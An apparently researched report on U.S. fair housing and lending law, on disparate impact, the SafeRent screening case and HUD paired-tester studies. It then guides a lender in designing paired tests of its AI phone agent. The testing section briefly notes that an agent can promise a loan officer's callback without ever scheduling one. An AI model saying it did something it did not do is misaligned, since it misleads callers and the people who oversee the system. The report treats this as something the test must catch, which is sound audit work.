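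The Supreme Court added limits, mostly to the first step. A plaintiff must identify a specific policy, and a one-time decision may not count as one. The plaintiff must also show that the policy causes the disparity. The Court said this "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for racial disparities they did not create. For example, the policy is not the cause if another law leaves the defendant no real choice.

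At the second step, the Court compared the defendant's burden to the "business necessity" defense in employment law. The employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power* required manual laborers to have a high school diploma and pass two intelligence tests, and it lost because it could not show that these requirements related to the work. But the Court also wanted businesses to have room to consider market factors. Quoting *Griggs*, it said the law targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

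HUD has proposed to delete its rule. The table shows how much of the test would remain.

| Part of the test | Support in court decisions | If HUD deletes its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral policies can violate the Act | The Supreme Court's main holding in 2015, and all nine federal appeals courts that had decided the question by the time Congress amended the Act in 1988 | Survives |
| The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the disparity | Required by the Supreme Court | Survives, though claims about predicted effects would rely on lower courts |
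| The defendant can justify the policy | The Supreme Court lets a defendant keep a policy it can prove is necessary to achieve a valid interest | Survives, but judges would decide how strong the interest must be |
| The plaintiff can offer a less discriminatory alternative | The Supreme Court drew this from employment cases | Probably survives, but the details are open |

The last part depends most on HUD. In the Texas case, the trial judge ruled against the state agency because it had not proved that there were no better alternatives. The appeals court reversed because HUD's new rule required the plaintiff to prove that a better alternative existed.

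The Supreme Court also put the burden of showing an alternative on plaintiffs, but in a way that could help defendants more. Under HUD's rule, a defendant that cannot justify its policy loses at the second step. The Court wrote that before rejecting a business justification, a judge must determine that the plaintiff has shown an available alternative. Read literally, this means a plaintiff needs an alternative even when the justification is weak. But the Court was describing employment law, which it said might not transfer exactly to housing. Without HUD's rule, each court would have to decide for itself whether this requirement applies.

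The Supreme Court could overturn *Inclusive Communities*. Three of the five justices in the majority have left the Court, and Justice Thomas argued in dissent that *Griggs*, the foundation of the decision, was "made of sand". But the Court is usually reluctant to overturn its reading of a statute, because Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees.

### Louis v. SafeRent

The case closest to lead scoring concerned tenant screening. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts run by Metropolitan Management Group. Metropolitan rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 that SafeRent Solutions calculates from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. She offered references from a landlord and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could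 not override the result. According to her complaint, she ended up in a worse apartment that cost $200 more a month.

Louis, Monica Douglas (another Black voucher holder) and a community organization sued both companies in 2022. They alleged that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters because it counted debts unrelated to rent and ignored housing vouchers. Landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated the scores.

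In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), federal judge Angel Kelley allowed the Fair Housing Act claims against both companies to proceed. She accepted that using the score to judge applicants was a specific policy. The plaintiffs had no figures on who had applied to Metropolitan's buildings, but they cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley reasoned that if low credit scores lead to rejections, and Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to have low scores, those renters will be rejected more often.

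SafeRent and Metropolitan argued that something other than credit history might have caused any disparity. Kelley replied that nearly all the factors in the score reflected the same financial history. She refused to penalize the plaintiffs for being unable to identify the weights, because SafeRent kept them secret. She also held it irrelevant that the companies had not created the wealth inequalities behind the credit scores, because they had "decided to rely on those inequities".

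That is a generous reading of robust causality. The Supreme Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, and a company could argue that it did not create racial gaps in credit scores. Kelley answers that the company creates a second disparity, in housing, when it chooses credit history as a criterion. Her argument is convincing where credit history poorly predicts whether the tenant will pay, as may be the case when the government pays 69% of the rent. It is weaker for a mortgage lender, which has better reasons to care about credit.

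Kelley also decided only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would support a claim. At this stage, some other federal courts also require plaintiffs to allege facts showing that a policy is artificial, arbitrary and unnecessary, while Kelley treated that phrase as a description of the law's purpose.

SafeRent's main defense was that landlords made the final decisions. Kelley rejected it because the Fair Housing Act bans certain acts and does not limit liability to the person who makes the decision. According to the complaint, SafeRent "effectively controls" the outcome because landlords cannot change its algorithm. The United States had filed a statement supporting the Act's application to screening companies, according to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*.

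Six days before Kelley's ruling, the same company, under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, had won a trial in Connecticut over a different part of its screening service. The judge found that the evidence did not prove that the company denied housing or made it unavailable. Together, the two rulings suggest that a scoring vendor may have to defend a lawsuit but can win if the evidence shows that its clients controlled the housing decisions.

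The SafeRent case settled before trial for $2.275 million, and Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) says that for five years, SafeRent may not include a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation in its reports on voucher holders, and landlords that request a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. SafeRent did not admit fault and maintains that its scores are legal, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

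A vendor that gives landlords a lead score based on a secret formula is in much the same position as SafeRent. A vendor whose agent only applies a landlord's own rules has a better argument that the landlord is in control, though it could still be liable for what its agent does. Metropolitan's experience should worry landlords more, because it stayed in the lawsuit even though it could not override the score. That inability also made SafeRent look more powerful.

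### A worked example

Suppose a mortgage lender receives 10,000 leads in a year, 6,000 from white people and 4,000 from Black people. Its loan officers have time to call 3,520 of them within an hour, and a score determines which ones. They call 2,400 of the white leads (40%) and 1,120 of the Black leads (28%) within that time. The lender would have to estimate the racial breakdown, since it generally may not ask leads about their race.

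The ratio of the two rates is 0.70. Employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the Fair Housing Act has no such threshold. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, a statistician would divide it by its standard error, using the overall callback rate of 35.2%:

z = 0.12 / √(0.352 × 0.648 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 12.3

A z of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. In a much smaller group, with calls to 24 of 60 white leads and 11 of 40 Black leads, z would be only 1.3, and chance could easily explain a similar gap.

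The plaintiff would identify the score and its cut-off as the policy being challenged. The lender might insist that the plaintiff name the feature responsible for the disparity, but Kelley accepted a whole score as the policy when its weights were secret. Identifying a policy would be harder if a language model ranked leads on an overall assessment of each conversation, without a fixed formula. The plaintiff could still challenge the lender's decision to let the model rank them.

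The lender might also argue that a slow call harms nobody because every lead can still apply online. This argument is risky because the lender has little reason to ration quick calls by score unless they make much difference to who gets a loan. If they do, Black leads are losing something valuable.

**Causation.** The lender's best argument is that Black and white leads differ in some way that it did not create. Suppose more of the Black leads are only browsing, and the lender's records look like this:

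| When they want to buy | White leads called within the hour | Black leads called within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months | 1,800 of 3,000 (60%) | 736 of 1,600 (46%) |
| Later | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 384 of 2,400 (16%) |
| All | 2,400 of 6,000 (40%) | 1,120 of 4,000 (28%) |

If loan officers had called Black leads at the same rates as white leads with similar timelines, they would have called 1,440 of them, or 36%. Timelines therefore explain 4 points of the 12-point gap. The other 8 points, or 320 missing calls, come from something else in the score.

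The lender would want to adjust for more features, and the plaintiff should object to some of those adjustments. For example, if Black callers had shorter calls, adjusting for call length would shrink the gap. But their calls may have been shorter because the agent misheard them, in which case the adjustment would hide some of the harm.

The lender could justify the score by arguing that loan officers have limited time and should spend it on likely buyers, which is an ordinary business aim. The plaintiff would accept the aim but dispute whether the score serves it. If the lender trained the score on past sales, ZIP code may predict sales only because staff used to call leads in some areas more quickly. A lender that had called a random sample of leads could answer this with evidence. Without one, it would resemble the employer in *Griggs*, which could not show that its tests measured anything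 relevant to the job.

The justification also depends on whether a person or an AI agent calls the leads. An AI agent's time costs little, so a lender has a much weaker case for using the score to decide whom the agent calls than for using it to ration calls by human staff.

Suppose the plaintiff's expert looks for a less discriminatory alternative by building a second score that omits ZIP code and phone type and uses the buyer's timeline and whether they already have a purchase contract. The expert compares it with the current score and with calling people in the order they arrive. Each of the three options uses 3,520 quick calls.

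| Rule | White leads called | Black leads called | Ratio | Loans made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 2,400 (40%) | 1,120 (28%) | 0.70 | 320 |
| Second score | 2,232 (37.2%) | 1,288 (32.2%) | 0.87 | 314 |
| Order of arrival | 2,112 (35.2%) | 1,408 (35.2%) | 1.00 | 250 |

Calling people in order of arrival closes the gap, but the lender loses 22% of its loans. A court would probably find that this approach does not serve the lender's legitimate needs.

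The second score is a much stronger alternative. It gives 168 more Black leads a quick call and loses the lender six loans, or about 2%. The lender would argue that an alternative must work equally well, and that the Supreme Court wanted to leave businesses free to make "profit-related decisions". The plaintiff would reply that HUD's rule requires only that the alternative serve the lender's interest, and doesn't say it must do so equally well. The loss is also small compared with the chance variation in the lender's annual total, which is about 18 loans in either direction (the square root of 320).

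The plaintiff has the better argument on these figures. The remaining gap of 5 points is close to the 4 points that buying timelines explained, so the second score removes most of the gap the lender could not explain. If using the second score had meant losing 40 loans, the lender would probably have the better argument. For losses in between, the law does not specify how much profit a company must give up.

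A lender should look for less discriminatory alternatives before anyone sues. The plaintiff has the legal burden of finding one, but the lender has the data and can search far more cheaply. It can remove one feature at a time, try a different target or cut-off, and retrain the model after each change. It should then compare sales and callback rates on leads not used in training. Often several models predict sales about equally well but rank different people highly, so the lender may find an alternative without losing accuracy.

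### Does the law push companies to consider race?

Critics argue that disparate-impact liability causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. HUD gave the fullest official version of this argument in August 2026, when it proposed to remove disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of HUD funding. A company cannot know whether its policies have unequal effects without analyzing their results by race. If it finds a disparity, the threat of a lawsuit pressures it to change the outcome, perhaps by treating people differently because of their race. HUD argues that the government violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection when it creates this pressure. It relies on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

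HUD's notice concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which the Supreme Court has read as banning only intentional discrimination. The Court has read the Fair Housing Act as also allowing disparate-impact claims, so HUD's argument from the scope of Title VI does not carry over to housing and mortgage leads, though its constitutional argument could.

The main reply is that the Supreme Court considered this danger in 2015 and set limits on liability to contain it. The Court warned that companies might adopt racial quotas if they could be held liable for statistics alone, which is one reason it required plaintiffs to prove that a company's policy caused the disparity. It told judges who find a violation to focus on ending the practice and to prefer race-neutral remedies. It also said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and that "mere awareness of race"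 does not by itself make those efforts unlawful.

A lender with the callback gap above could respond in several ways, and the objection is stronger against some than others.

| Response | Does it treat individual leads differently because of race? |
|---|---|
| Add points to the scores of Black leads | Yes |
| Require that 40% of quick calls go to Black leads | Yes |
| Remove ZIP code because it adds little accuracy | No |
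| Choose the second score because it narrows the racial gap | No, but race influenced the choice of rule |

Adding points to leads' scores based on race and setting racial quotas are disparate treatment, and the Fair Housing Act forbids them even when the lender's motive is to avoid a lawsuit. Removing a feature that predicts little is safe, because the lender would have a reason to remove it even if it had never looked at race.

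Choosing the second score is the difficult case. Everyone gets a score under the same rule, but a white lead who would have received a quick call under the old rule could complain that the lender changed it because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the results by race, but it did not question employers' efforts to make a selection process fair in advance. A lender is therefore safer comparing scores before using one than overriding the results for particular leads afterwards.

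The objection is a good reason to avoid racial targets and to let companies keep rules that work, but not to keep a rule that is useless. In the example, the lender's old score sent loan officers to areas they already favored, and the lender can correct that without considering any lead's race. Accepting HUD's constitutional argument in full would probably require overturning *Inclusive Communities*, which only the Supreme Court can do.

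### When someone chooses a proxy on purpose

Under the CFPB's current reading, the 12-point gap would violate ECOA only if someone had designed or used the score to produce it.

Suppose a sales manager decides that people from six mostly Black ZIP codes are "not our customers" and asks the vendor to lower their scores. This is disparate treatment even if the manager does not dislike Black people and only assumes that Black buyers rarely qualify, because the manager is still using ZIP codes to sort people by race.

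A plaintiff would rarely find such a plain instruction and would more often rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a feature that predicts almost nothing, a cut-off that moved after a manager saw figures by race, or a decision to ignore a better predictor that was available. A callback ratio of 0.70 could support the case but would not prove intent by itself.

Machine learning makes intent harder to establish, because a model can find a proxy that nobody chose. It might learn that leads with certain first names rarely become customers, perhaps because staff used to ignore them. If an analyst reports this and the lender keeps using the names, the lender knows about the effect, but knowledge is not the same as purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm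 to a group, not merely in spite of it. A judge or jury could still infer purpose if the lender had no other good reason to keep using the names.

The CFPB's wording also covers proxies meant to help a group. A lender that gives extra points to mostly Black ZIP codes to even out its callbacks could break the same rule as the sales manager. Removing features that do not predict sales, and recording the evidence for doing so, is much safer.

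## What paired-tester studies do and what they found

In a paired test, two people who are alike except for one protected characteristic make the same inquiry, and someone else compares how the company treated them. Outsiders rarely see the company emails that might reveal an intent to discriminate, so these tests give them another kind of evidence. Scholars and community groups ran the first such tests in the 1950s and called them audits. Fair housing groups later used them to enforce the law, and HUD has used them since 1977 to measure discrimination nationwide.

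### How human testers run a paired test

Aranda and Sewell (2015), in *Fair Housing Testing*, describe how the Urban Institute, a research organization, chose testers for HUD's studies. Coordinators turned away people who worked in housing or had close family who did, and people who doubted they could stay objective. They matched the rest into pairs by age, gender and personality. Each tester attended a five- to six-hour training session and completed a practice test, including the paperwork. More recent studies also cap the number of tests per person, which limits how much one tester's manner can affect the results.

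Before each test, the coordinator assigns both testers a household, job and income. Oh and Yinger explain in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (2015) that researchers pick an advertised home at random and assign both testers enough income for it. HUD's national studies gave the minority tester slightly more income, so a landlord could not blame that tester's finances for worse treatment.

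The testers contact the agent separately, close together in time but not so close that the agent becomes suspicious. Most studies randomize which tester goes first. Both ask about the advertised home and anything similar, and neither mentions a preference that might steer the agent's suggestions.

Afterwards, each tester fills in a form without talking to the other, recording facts such as how many homes the agent mentioned, what rent they quoted and which questions they asked. A coordinator reviews each form with the tester to catch mistakes, and analysts then compare the two forms. In HUD's research studies, testers do not learn the results of their own tests.

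Testers who know the purpose of a study may expect discrimination and see it where there is none, so some researchers hide the purpose. HUD's researchers did not hide it in 1989 or 2000, because testers could see the racial mix at the training sessions and would have guessed. The researchers also wanted to prepare testers for bad experiences, such as one in 1989 when an agent saw a Black tester get out of a car and drove away.

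### Gross and net measures

A single paired test can be misleading. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent who showed a white tester two apartments. Two hours later, the same office told the Hispanic tester paired with him that nothing was available. The office may have discriminated, or other customers may have taken both apartments in the meantime. Researchers therefore run many tests and count the discordant pairs, in which one tester got the favorable outcome and the other did not.

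The gross measure is the share of all pairs in which the control tester, usually the white one, did better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the other tester did better. Suppose researchers test 100 landlords, of whom 15 discriminate against Black renters and five against white renters. The other 80 don't discriminate, but the white tester does better by chance at ten of them and the Black tester does better by chance at another ten.

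| Landlords | Number | White tester did better | Black tester did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not discriminate | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Discriminate against Black renters | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Discriminate against white renters | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 15 |

The true share of landlords who discriminate against Black renters is 15%. The gross measure is 25%, which is too high because it includes ten cases of unequal treatment that happened by chance. The net measure is 10%, which is too low because it also subtracts the five landlords who favor Black renters.

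Which measure is more accurate depends on why minority testers sometimes do better. HUD's researchers examined this in 2000 by sending three testers, two of them of the same race, to some offices in two metropolitan areas. Any difference in how the two same-race testers were treated had to come from something other than race. According to *Housing Discrimination Today*, a 2015 issue of HUD's research journal *Cityscape*, the results suggested that most or all of the cases favoring minority testers were random. HUD's 2012 study therefore emphasized net measures.

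The gross and net measures can differ widely. In the 2012 study, agents told one renter about more homes than the other in about half of in-person visits. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports a net advantage of 9 percentage points for white over Black testers. Together these figures imply a gross measure of about 30%. In a separate HUD experiment, researchers sent 6,833 pairs of emails to landlords, who favored heterosexual couples over gay male couples in 15.9% of pairs and over lesbian couples in 15.6%. The net measure was statistically significant only for gay men.

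A net measure can also hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. For example, averaging Grok 2's two results for Hispanic buyers in New York would hide the discrimination in each.

Researchers have also struggled to summarize a test that records many outcomes. If they count a pair as white-favored whenever the white tester did better on any outcome, many pairs will qualify by chance. With ten independent outcomes that each favor the white tester by accident 10% of the time, 65% of pairs would count as white-favored (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 2012 researchers reported seven key outcomes instead of a single headline figure, and measured the severity of unequal treatment by the average difference in the number of homes recommended and shown.

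### Fewer homes for minority renters and buyers

The 2012 study is the largest of HUD's four national studies of racial and ethnic discrimination. It included 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for sales. Agents rarely refused to deal with anyone, and they almost always told renters about at least one home. But they offered most minority testers fewer homes than they offered their white partners.

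| Testers | Homes the agent told them about, compared with white partners | Homes the agent showed them, compared with white partners |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

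Black renters learned about one fewer home for every five visits. None of these renters or buyers would have noticed the difference from a single conversation.

The researchers also examined the phone calls and emails before a visit, which the earlier studies had not analyzed. White and minority renters got appointments at nearly the same rate, while agents denied Black buyers an appointment 2.4 percentage points more often than white buyers. Coders also guessed each tester's race from their name and a recording of their speech. Among renters, though, agents were significantly more likely to deny an appointment to Black and Asian testers whose race the coders could identify than to minority testers whom the coders took for white. This is probably the study's most relevant result for a company whose AI agent handles first calls.

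The three earlier studies show how discrimination changed. HUD's 1977 study ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas, pairing Black and white testers, and agents commonly told Black testers that nothing was available. The 1989 study added Hispanic testers and found about as much discrimination against Black homeseekers as in 1977, but in subtler forms. By 2000, discrimination had declined for Black renters and buyers and for Hispanic buyers, but not for Hispanic renters. The 2000 study also tested Native American renters in three metropolitan areas, where the net measure was 18%, higher than for any other group. HUD changed its methods between studies, so only the broad trend is reliable.

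HUD's figures probably understate discrimination. Researchers sampled only advertised homes, gave testers ample incomes and stopped before anyone applied. In most of the metropolitan areas, the average minority household earned less than the testers claimed to. Freiberg and Squires (2015), in *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing*, also report that many fair housing violators in the New York region had adapted their practices to elude testers.

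### Steering between neighborhoods

Paired tests give conflicting answers about steering, partly because researchers define it differently. In the 2012 sales tests, agents were significantly more likely to show white buyers the whiter neighborhoods. When they did, the white share of residents was about 17 percentage points higher in the white tester's neighborhoods than in the partner's. But agents also often showed the partner the whiter neighborhoods, with a difference of 14 to 15 points. Across all tests, the neighborhoods agents recommended to white buyers were less than 2 points whiter on average.

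The economists Peter Christensen and Christopher Timmins reanalyzed the same HUD tests and found that agents steered minority buyers toward neighborhoods with less economic opportunity and more crime and pollution, even after accounting for the home each tester had asked about. Both results can be true because two neighborhoods can have the same share of white residents and very different schools. A company that checks only the racial makeup of the neighborhoods its agent recommends could miss this steering.

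The Long Island newspaper Newsday published a paired-test investigation of real estate agents in 2019. *Testing the Market*, a teaching case study, describes three years of undercover work with trained testers who had identical finances and housing needs. Newsday ran 86 tests and found evidence that the minority tester got worse treatment in 49% of those with Black testers, 39% with Hispanic testers and 19% with Asian testers. These figures are far higher than HUD's but not comparable to them. Newsday did not subtract the cases in which the minority tester did better, so its figures are closer to gross measures. Its recordings are stronger evidence than its percentages, because a viewer can hear the same agent recommend an area to one tester and warn the other about it.

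### Tests of mortgage lenders before anyone applies

Paired tests are useful in lending because public mortgage data do not record unequal treatment that happens before an application. In *Mortgage Lending in Chicago and Los Angeles*, Ross, Turner and colleagues (2005) analyzed about 250 tests that the Urban Institute ran for HUD in 2000. Testers posed as first-time buyers who had small savings and one or two minor credit problems, such as a late payment, but could afford a median-priced home with 5% down. Each asked a loan officer how much house they could afford and which loans might suit them, and repeated the request up to three times if the officer did not answer.

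The researchers chose lenders in proportion to their loan volume and then picked a branch at random. They compared six outcomes:

- whether the tester got the information requested
- the loan or house price the officer suggested
- the number of loan products discussed
- the amount of coaching, such as advice on paying down debt
- whether the lender got in touch afterwards
- whether the officer encouraged the tester to consider a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA)

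The last item counted as worse treatment because FHA loans cost more than conventional ones.

In Chicago, Black and Hispanic testers got less information and help than their white partners. In Los Angeles, minority testers did worse on some outcomes, but the overall pattern did not differ significantly from equal treatment. Chicago's larger lenders treated minority testers better than its smaller ones did. Lenders with many Black applicants treated Black testers better than lenders with mostly white applicants did. A lender therefore cannot assume that results from one city, or from a competitor, apply to its own staff or software.

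Email makes such tests much cheaper. Researchers write several versions of a message, assign sender names at random and email hundreds or thousands of people. Andrew Hanson, an economist then at Marquette University, and colleagues emailed mortgage loan originators under names that suggested a Black or a white sender, and also varied the credit score the sender claimed. They reported in a 2016 paper that, by the net measure, 1.8% of originators discriminated by not replying. A Black-sounding name reduced replies about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

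Marquette University's announcement of the study, *Economist finds discriminatory lending practices in mortgage industry* (2016), described Black borrowers as "far more likely" to be ignored, which exaggerates a net difference of 1.8 percentage points. But a lender with the same gap and 100,000 Black leads a year would ignore about 1,800 of them because of race.

### Heckman's criticism

In 1993 the economist James Heckman and the legal scholar Peter Siegelman argued that matching testers on paper does not make them identical. One may be warmer, more confident or better at explaining their finances. If such differences happen to correlate with race, the results will overstate or understate discrimination. Running more tests does not solve the problem if the same few people do all the testing.

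John Yinger, a leading researcher on housing tests, replied that these differences are unlikely to matter much in housing. Agents ask customers about only a few traits, and the test coordinators assign those. HUD's 2000 study also recorded the testers' real incomes and education, and adjusting for them barely changed the results. Traits that nobody recorded could still have had an effect. Email tests address this problem better because researchers can send the same text under either name.

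Heckman also objected that the result can depend on how qualified the testers look, even if the two groups are equal on average. Suppose a loan officer encourages everyone whose overall impression scores above 50 points. Part of the score comes from the assigned finances and the rest from things that coordinators cannot control. The uncontrolled part averages zero for both groups but varies more among Black testers, with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5.

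| Impression from the assigned finances | White testers encouraged | Black testers encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 98% | 84% |
| 45 points | 16% | 31% |

The officer applies the same threshold to everyone, yet seems to favor white testers when the pair looks strong and Black testers when it looks weak. This happens because extra variation lowers a group's chances of passing when the group is above the threshold and raises them when it is below.

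Researchers can test at more than one level of qualification. The economist David Neumark showed in 2012 how to use such variation to separate real discrimination from this effect. HUD's researchers used only well-qualified testers, so their results do not show how marginal customers are treated, though Turner and colleagues cite earlier research in which marginal testers met more discrimination. A company testing an AI agent can easily vary the caller's finances and use the same words for every caller.

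Heckman's second objection is weaker as a legal defense than as a statistical point. A loan officer who offers Black customers less help because they seem less predictable commits disparate treatment, whether or not they actually are.

### What courts accept

Landlords have argued that testing is entrapment because testers do not really want a home. Courts have generally rejected this argument because a tester asks the same questions as any other customer and the agent is only doing their normal job.

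In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester can sue under the Fair Housing Act if she is lied to about available housing because of her race. A fair housing group near Richmond, Virginia, had sent a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester to ask the same company about apartments. The company told Coleman that it had none available but told the white tester that it had some. Coleman could sue even if she had expected the lie and never intended to rent, because section 3604(d) protects "any person". The white tester could not sue as a tester because the company had told him the truth.

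The Court also allowed the group to sue if the company's practices had impaired its counseling and referral services and drained its resources. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court limited that part of the decision, holding that an organization cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose a practice. The ruling did not affect Coleman's own claim, so a tester who was lied to is still the safest plaintiff.

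*Havens* applies to an AI leasing agent that tells one tester the building is full and offers another a viewing. It applies less clearly if the agent answers both truthfully but ranks one of them last, because neither tester has received false information.

Testers' right to sue is less settled under ECOA. The statute makes a lender liable to an "aggrieved applicant", and a tester normally stops before applying because putting false information on a loan application is illegal. If the AI agent evaluates a tester's invented finances and turns her down, she could argue that the call became an application, but the lender would reply that she never wanted credit. The Townstone decision does not settle whether a private tester can sue, because the CFPB brought that case.

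The government faces fewer obstacles than private groups. In 2016, the CFPB and the Justice Department used testing evidence in a joint ECOA case against BancorpSouth Bank. According to the CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), neither agency had by then based a small business lending suit on such tests. A private group that tests a mortgage agent can also invoke the Fair Housing Act, but section 3604(d), on which *Havens* relied, concerns the availability of homes, not loans, so that decision does not automatically extend to mortgage testing.

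Under recent HUD research contracts, nobody may use test results about a particular landlord in a lawsuit, though HUD may use them to decide whom to investigate. Enforcement testers may test one company repeatedly and adapt to what happens, whereas researchers need a representative sample and a fixed script.

### Words, offers and follow-up

An AI agent can treat callers unequally in what it says, what it offers and whether it gets back to them. Different parts of the system often control these, so fixing one may not fix the others.

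The CFPB and the Justice Department measured all three in a 2023 pilot with small business loans. Eighteen testers made 50 pairs of visits, 100 in total, to branches of 23 large banks in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Nassau County, New York. One Black and one white tester of the same sex made each pair of visits, and the Black tester had a slightly stronger business. The testers secretly recorded the visits and answered more than 70 questions afterwards, while coordinators watched the testers' phone and email accounts for follow-up.

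| What the testers experienced | White testers | Black testers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging and discouraging behaviors, on a scale from 0 to 16 where higher is more encouraging | 9.56 | 8.80 | Yes |
| Banker discussed a product the tester had not asked about | 39% | 59% | Yes |
| Bank got in touch after the visit | 27% | 33% | No |

The unrequested products included credit cards and loans secured by the owner's house, which were generally worse for these businesses. In one pair, both testers asked for business credit, but a banker directed the Black tester to a home equity line of credit and recommended a business line of credit to the white tester.

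The CFPB warns against generalizing these findings to the wider market or to any particular bank. The researchers used one-sided significance tests, which look only for worse treatment of Black testers. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value for the encouragement gap, from 0.03 to 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for unrequested products would probably still be significant. The two testers met the same banker in only 56% of pairs, so some differences in treatment may reflect different staff.

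White testers did better on 48 of the 62 survey measures, and Black testers did better on ten. The same 50 pairs produced every measure, and a friendly banker would improve many of them at once, so this count is weaker evidence for the main result than 62 separate experiments would be.

Housing tests have found the clearest and most consistent differences in the homes agents offered. In HUD's 2012 tests, agents also asked Black renters more questions about their credit standing and were more likely to tell white renters about discounts and negotiable deposits. One agent refused to meet a Black tester posing as a buyer until she had spoken to a lender, but gave the white tester paired with her an appointment without asking about prequalification.

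Some remarks are evidence of steering even without comparing how the two testers were treated. An agent in Albuquerque told a white tester to avoid the south of the city because it had "too many Hispanics". Only the white tester heard this, so a company that listens only to calls from minority testers would miss such steering.

Evidence on follow-up is the most limited. Hanson and colleagues found that loan originators were more likely to send further emails to white borrowers. The CFPB found no significant difference, but its sample was too small to detect gaps below about 15 to 20 percentage points. Measuring follow-up requires recording contact after the conversation ends, so the CFPB's coordinators had to keep the testers' phone and email accounts open and wait.

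## Designing a paired test for an AI agent

Unlike HUD's researchers, a company that tests its own AI agent can send exactly the same words twice, place hundreds of calls in a day and read each lead's record afterwards. But the test has to account for an agent that may treat the same caller differently on two calls in a row. The steps below use the example of a mortgage lender that wants to know whether its phone agent passes Black callers to a loan officer as often as white callers with the same finances.

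### Step 1: Fix the question and the outcome

The lender should choose one main outcome before it places any calls and record the choice in a dated plan. Otherwise it could look through many outcomes afterwards and pick the most convenient one. In the example, the outcome is whether a loan officer phones the lead within one working day. Each call has a yes-or-no result, and a pair is discordant if its two results differ.

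Results are more credible when there is outside proof of when the plan was written. Lo chose which main outcomes to measure in the New York rental audit before running it but never filed the plan with a public registry, so readers have to rely on the timestamps of the project's files. A lender could get outside proof by sending its plan to an outside lawyer before the test.

The test should measure what the system did rather than what the agent said, because an agent can promise a call from a loan officer and then fail to schedule one. Some recent tests of voice agents therefore check the records the agent leaves. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customers to phone agents for banks, insurers and other businesses, then compares the final records with correct ones written in advance. A lender can check the score, route and scheduled callback in its lead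 database in the same way.

The plan also needs a rule for calls that go wrong. Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, distinguish failed interactions, such as off-topic replies or calls that end early, from biased content in a coherent reply. Both count in the example, because a caller whose conversation fails does not reach a loan officer. Bhosale and colleagues reran a call when their own equipment failed but scored it when the agent did not respond. A lender that excluded every confused call would lose evidence that its agent cannot understand some accents.

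Finally, the lender has to decide how much of the system to test. Lo gave models a fixed list of apartments instead of testing commercial products, because an outsider cannot tell whether a product's model rejected a cheap apartment or its search never found it. That design helps locate a fault but does not show what customers experience. The lender should test the whole system first, then test the parts separately if it finds a gap.

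### Step 2: Build the caller profiles

A profile is a fact sheet with an answer to every question the agent is likely to ask. Both callers in a pair use the same sheet. It should specify which facts the caller volunteers and which she gives only when asked, because she may lose the callback if the agent doesn't ask.

Suppose each caller earns $7,000 a month and wants a house with a mortgage payment of $1,900. The lender limits total debt payments to 45% of income.

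| Level | Existing monthly debts | Debt payments as a share of income | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $500 | 34% | Arrange a callback |
| Borderline | $1,200 | 44% | Arrange a callback |
| Over the limit | $1,700 | 51% | Explain the limit and how paying off debt would help |

Testing at several levels of qualification addresses one of Heckman's criticisms, that a result can depend on how qualified the testers look. It also covers borderline callers, for whom the agent has the most discretion. For pairs over the limit, the useful comparison is between the advice the agent gives each tester.

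The lender should write many different profiles instead of repeating a few, because repeated tests of the same profile are not independent evidence. For this reason, Lo made 6,840 calls in the main part of the audit but treated the sample for comparing identities as 150, the number of invented renters. The lender can vary the house price, down payment, job and buying timeline, and adjust the debts to keep each profile at its level.

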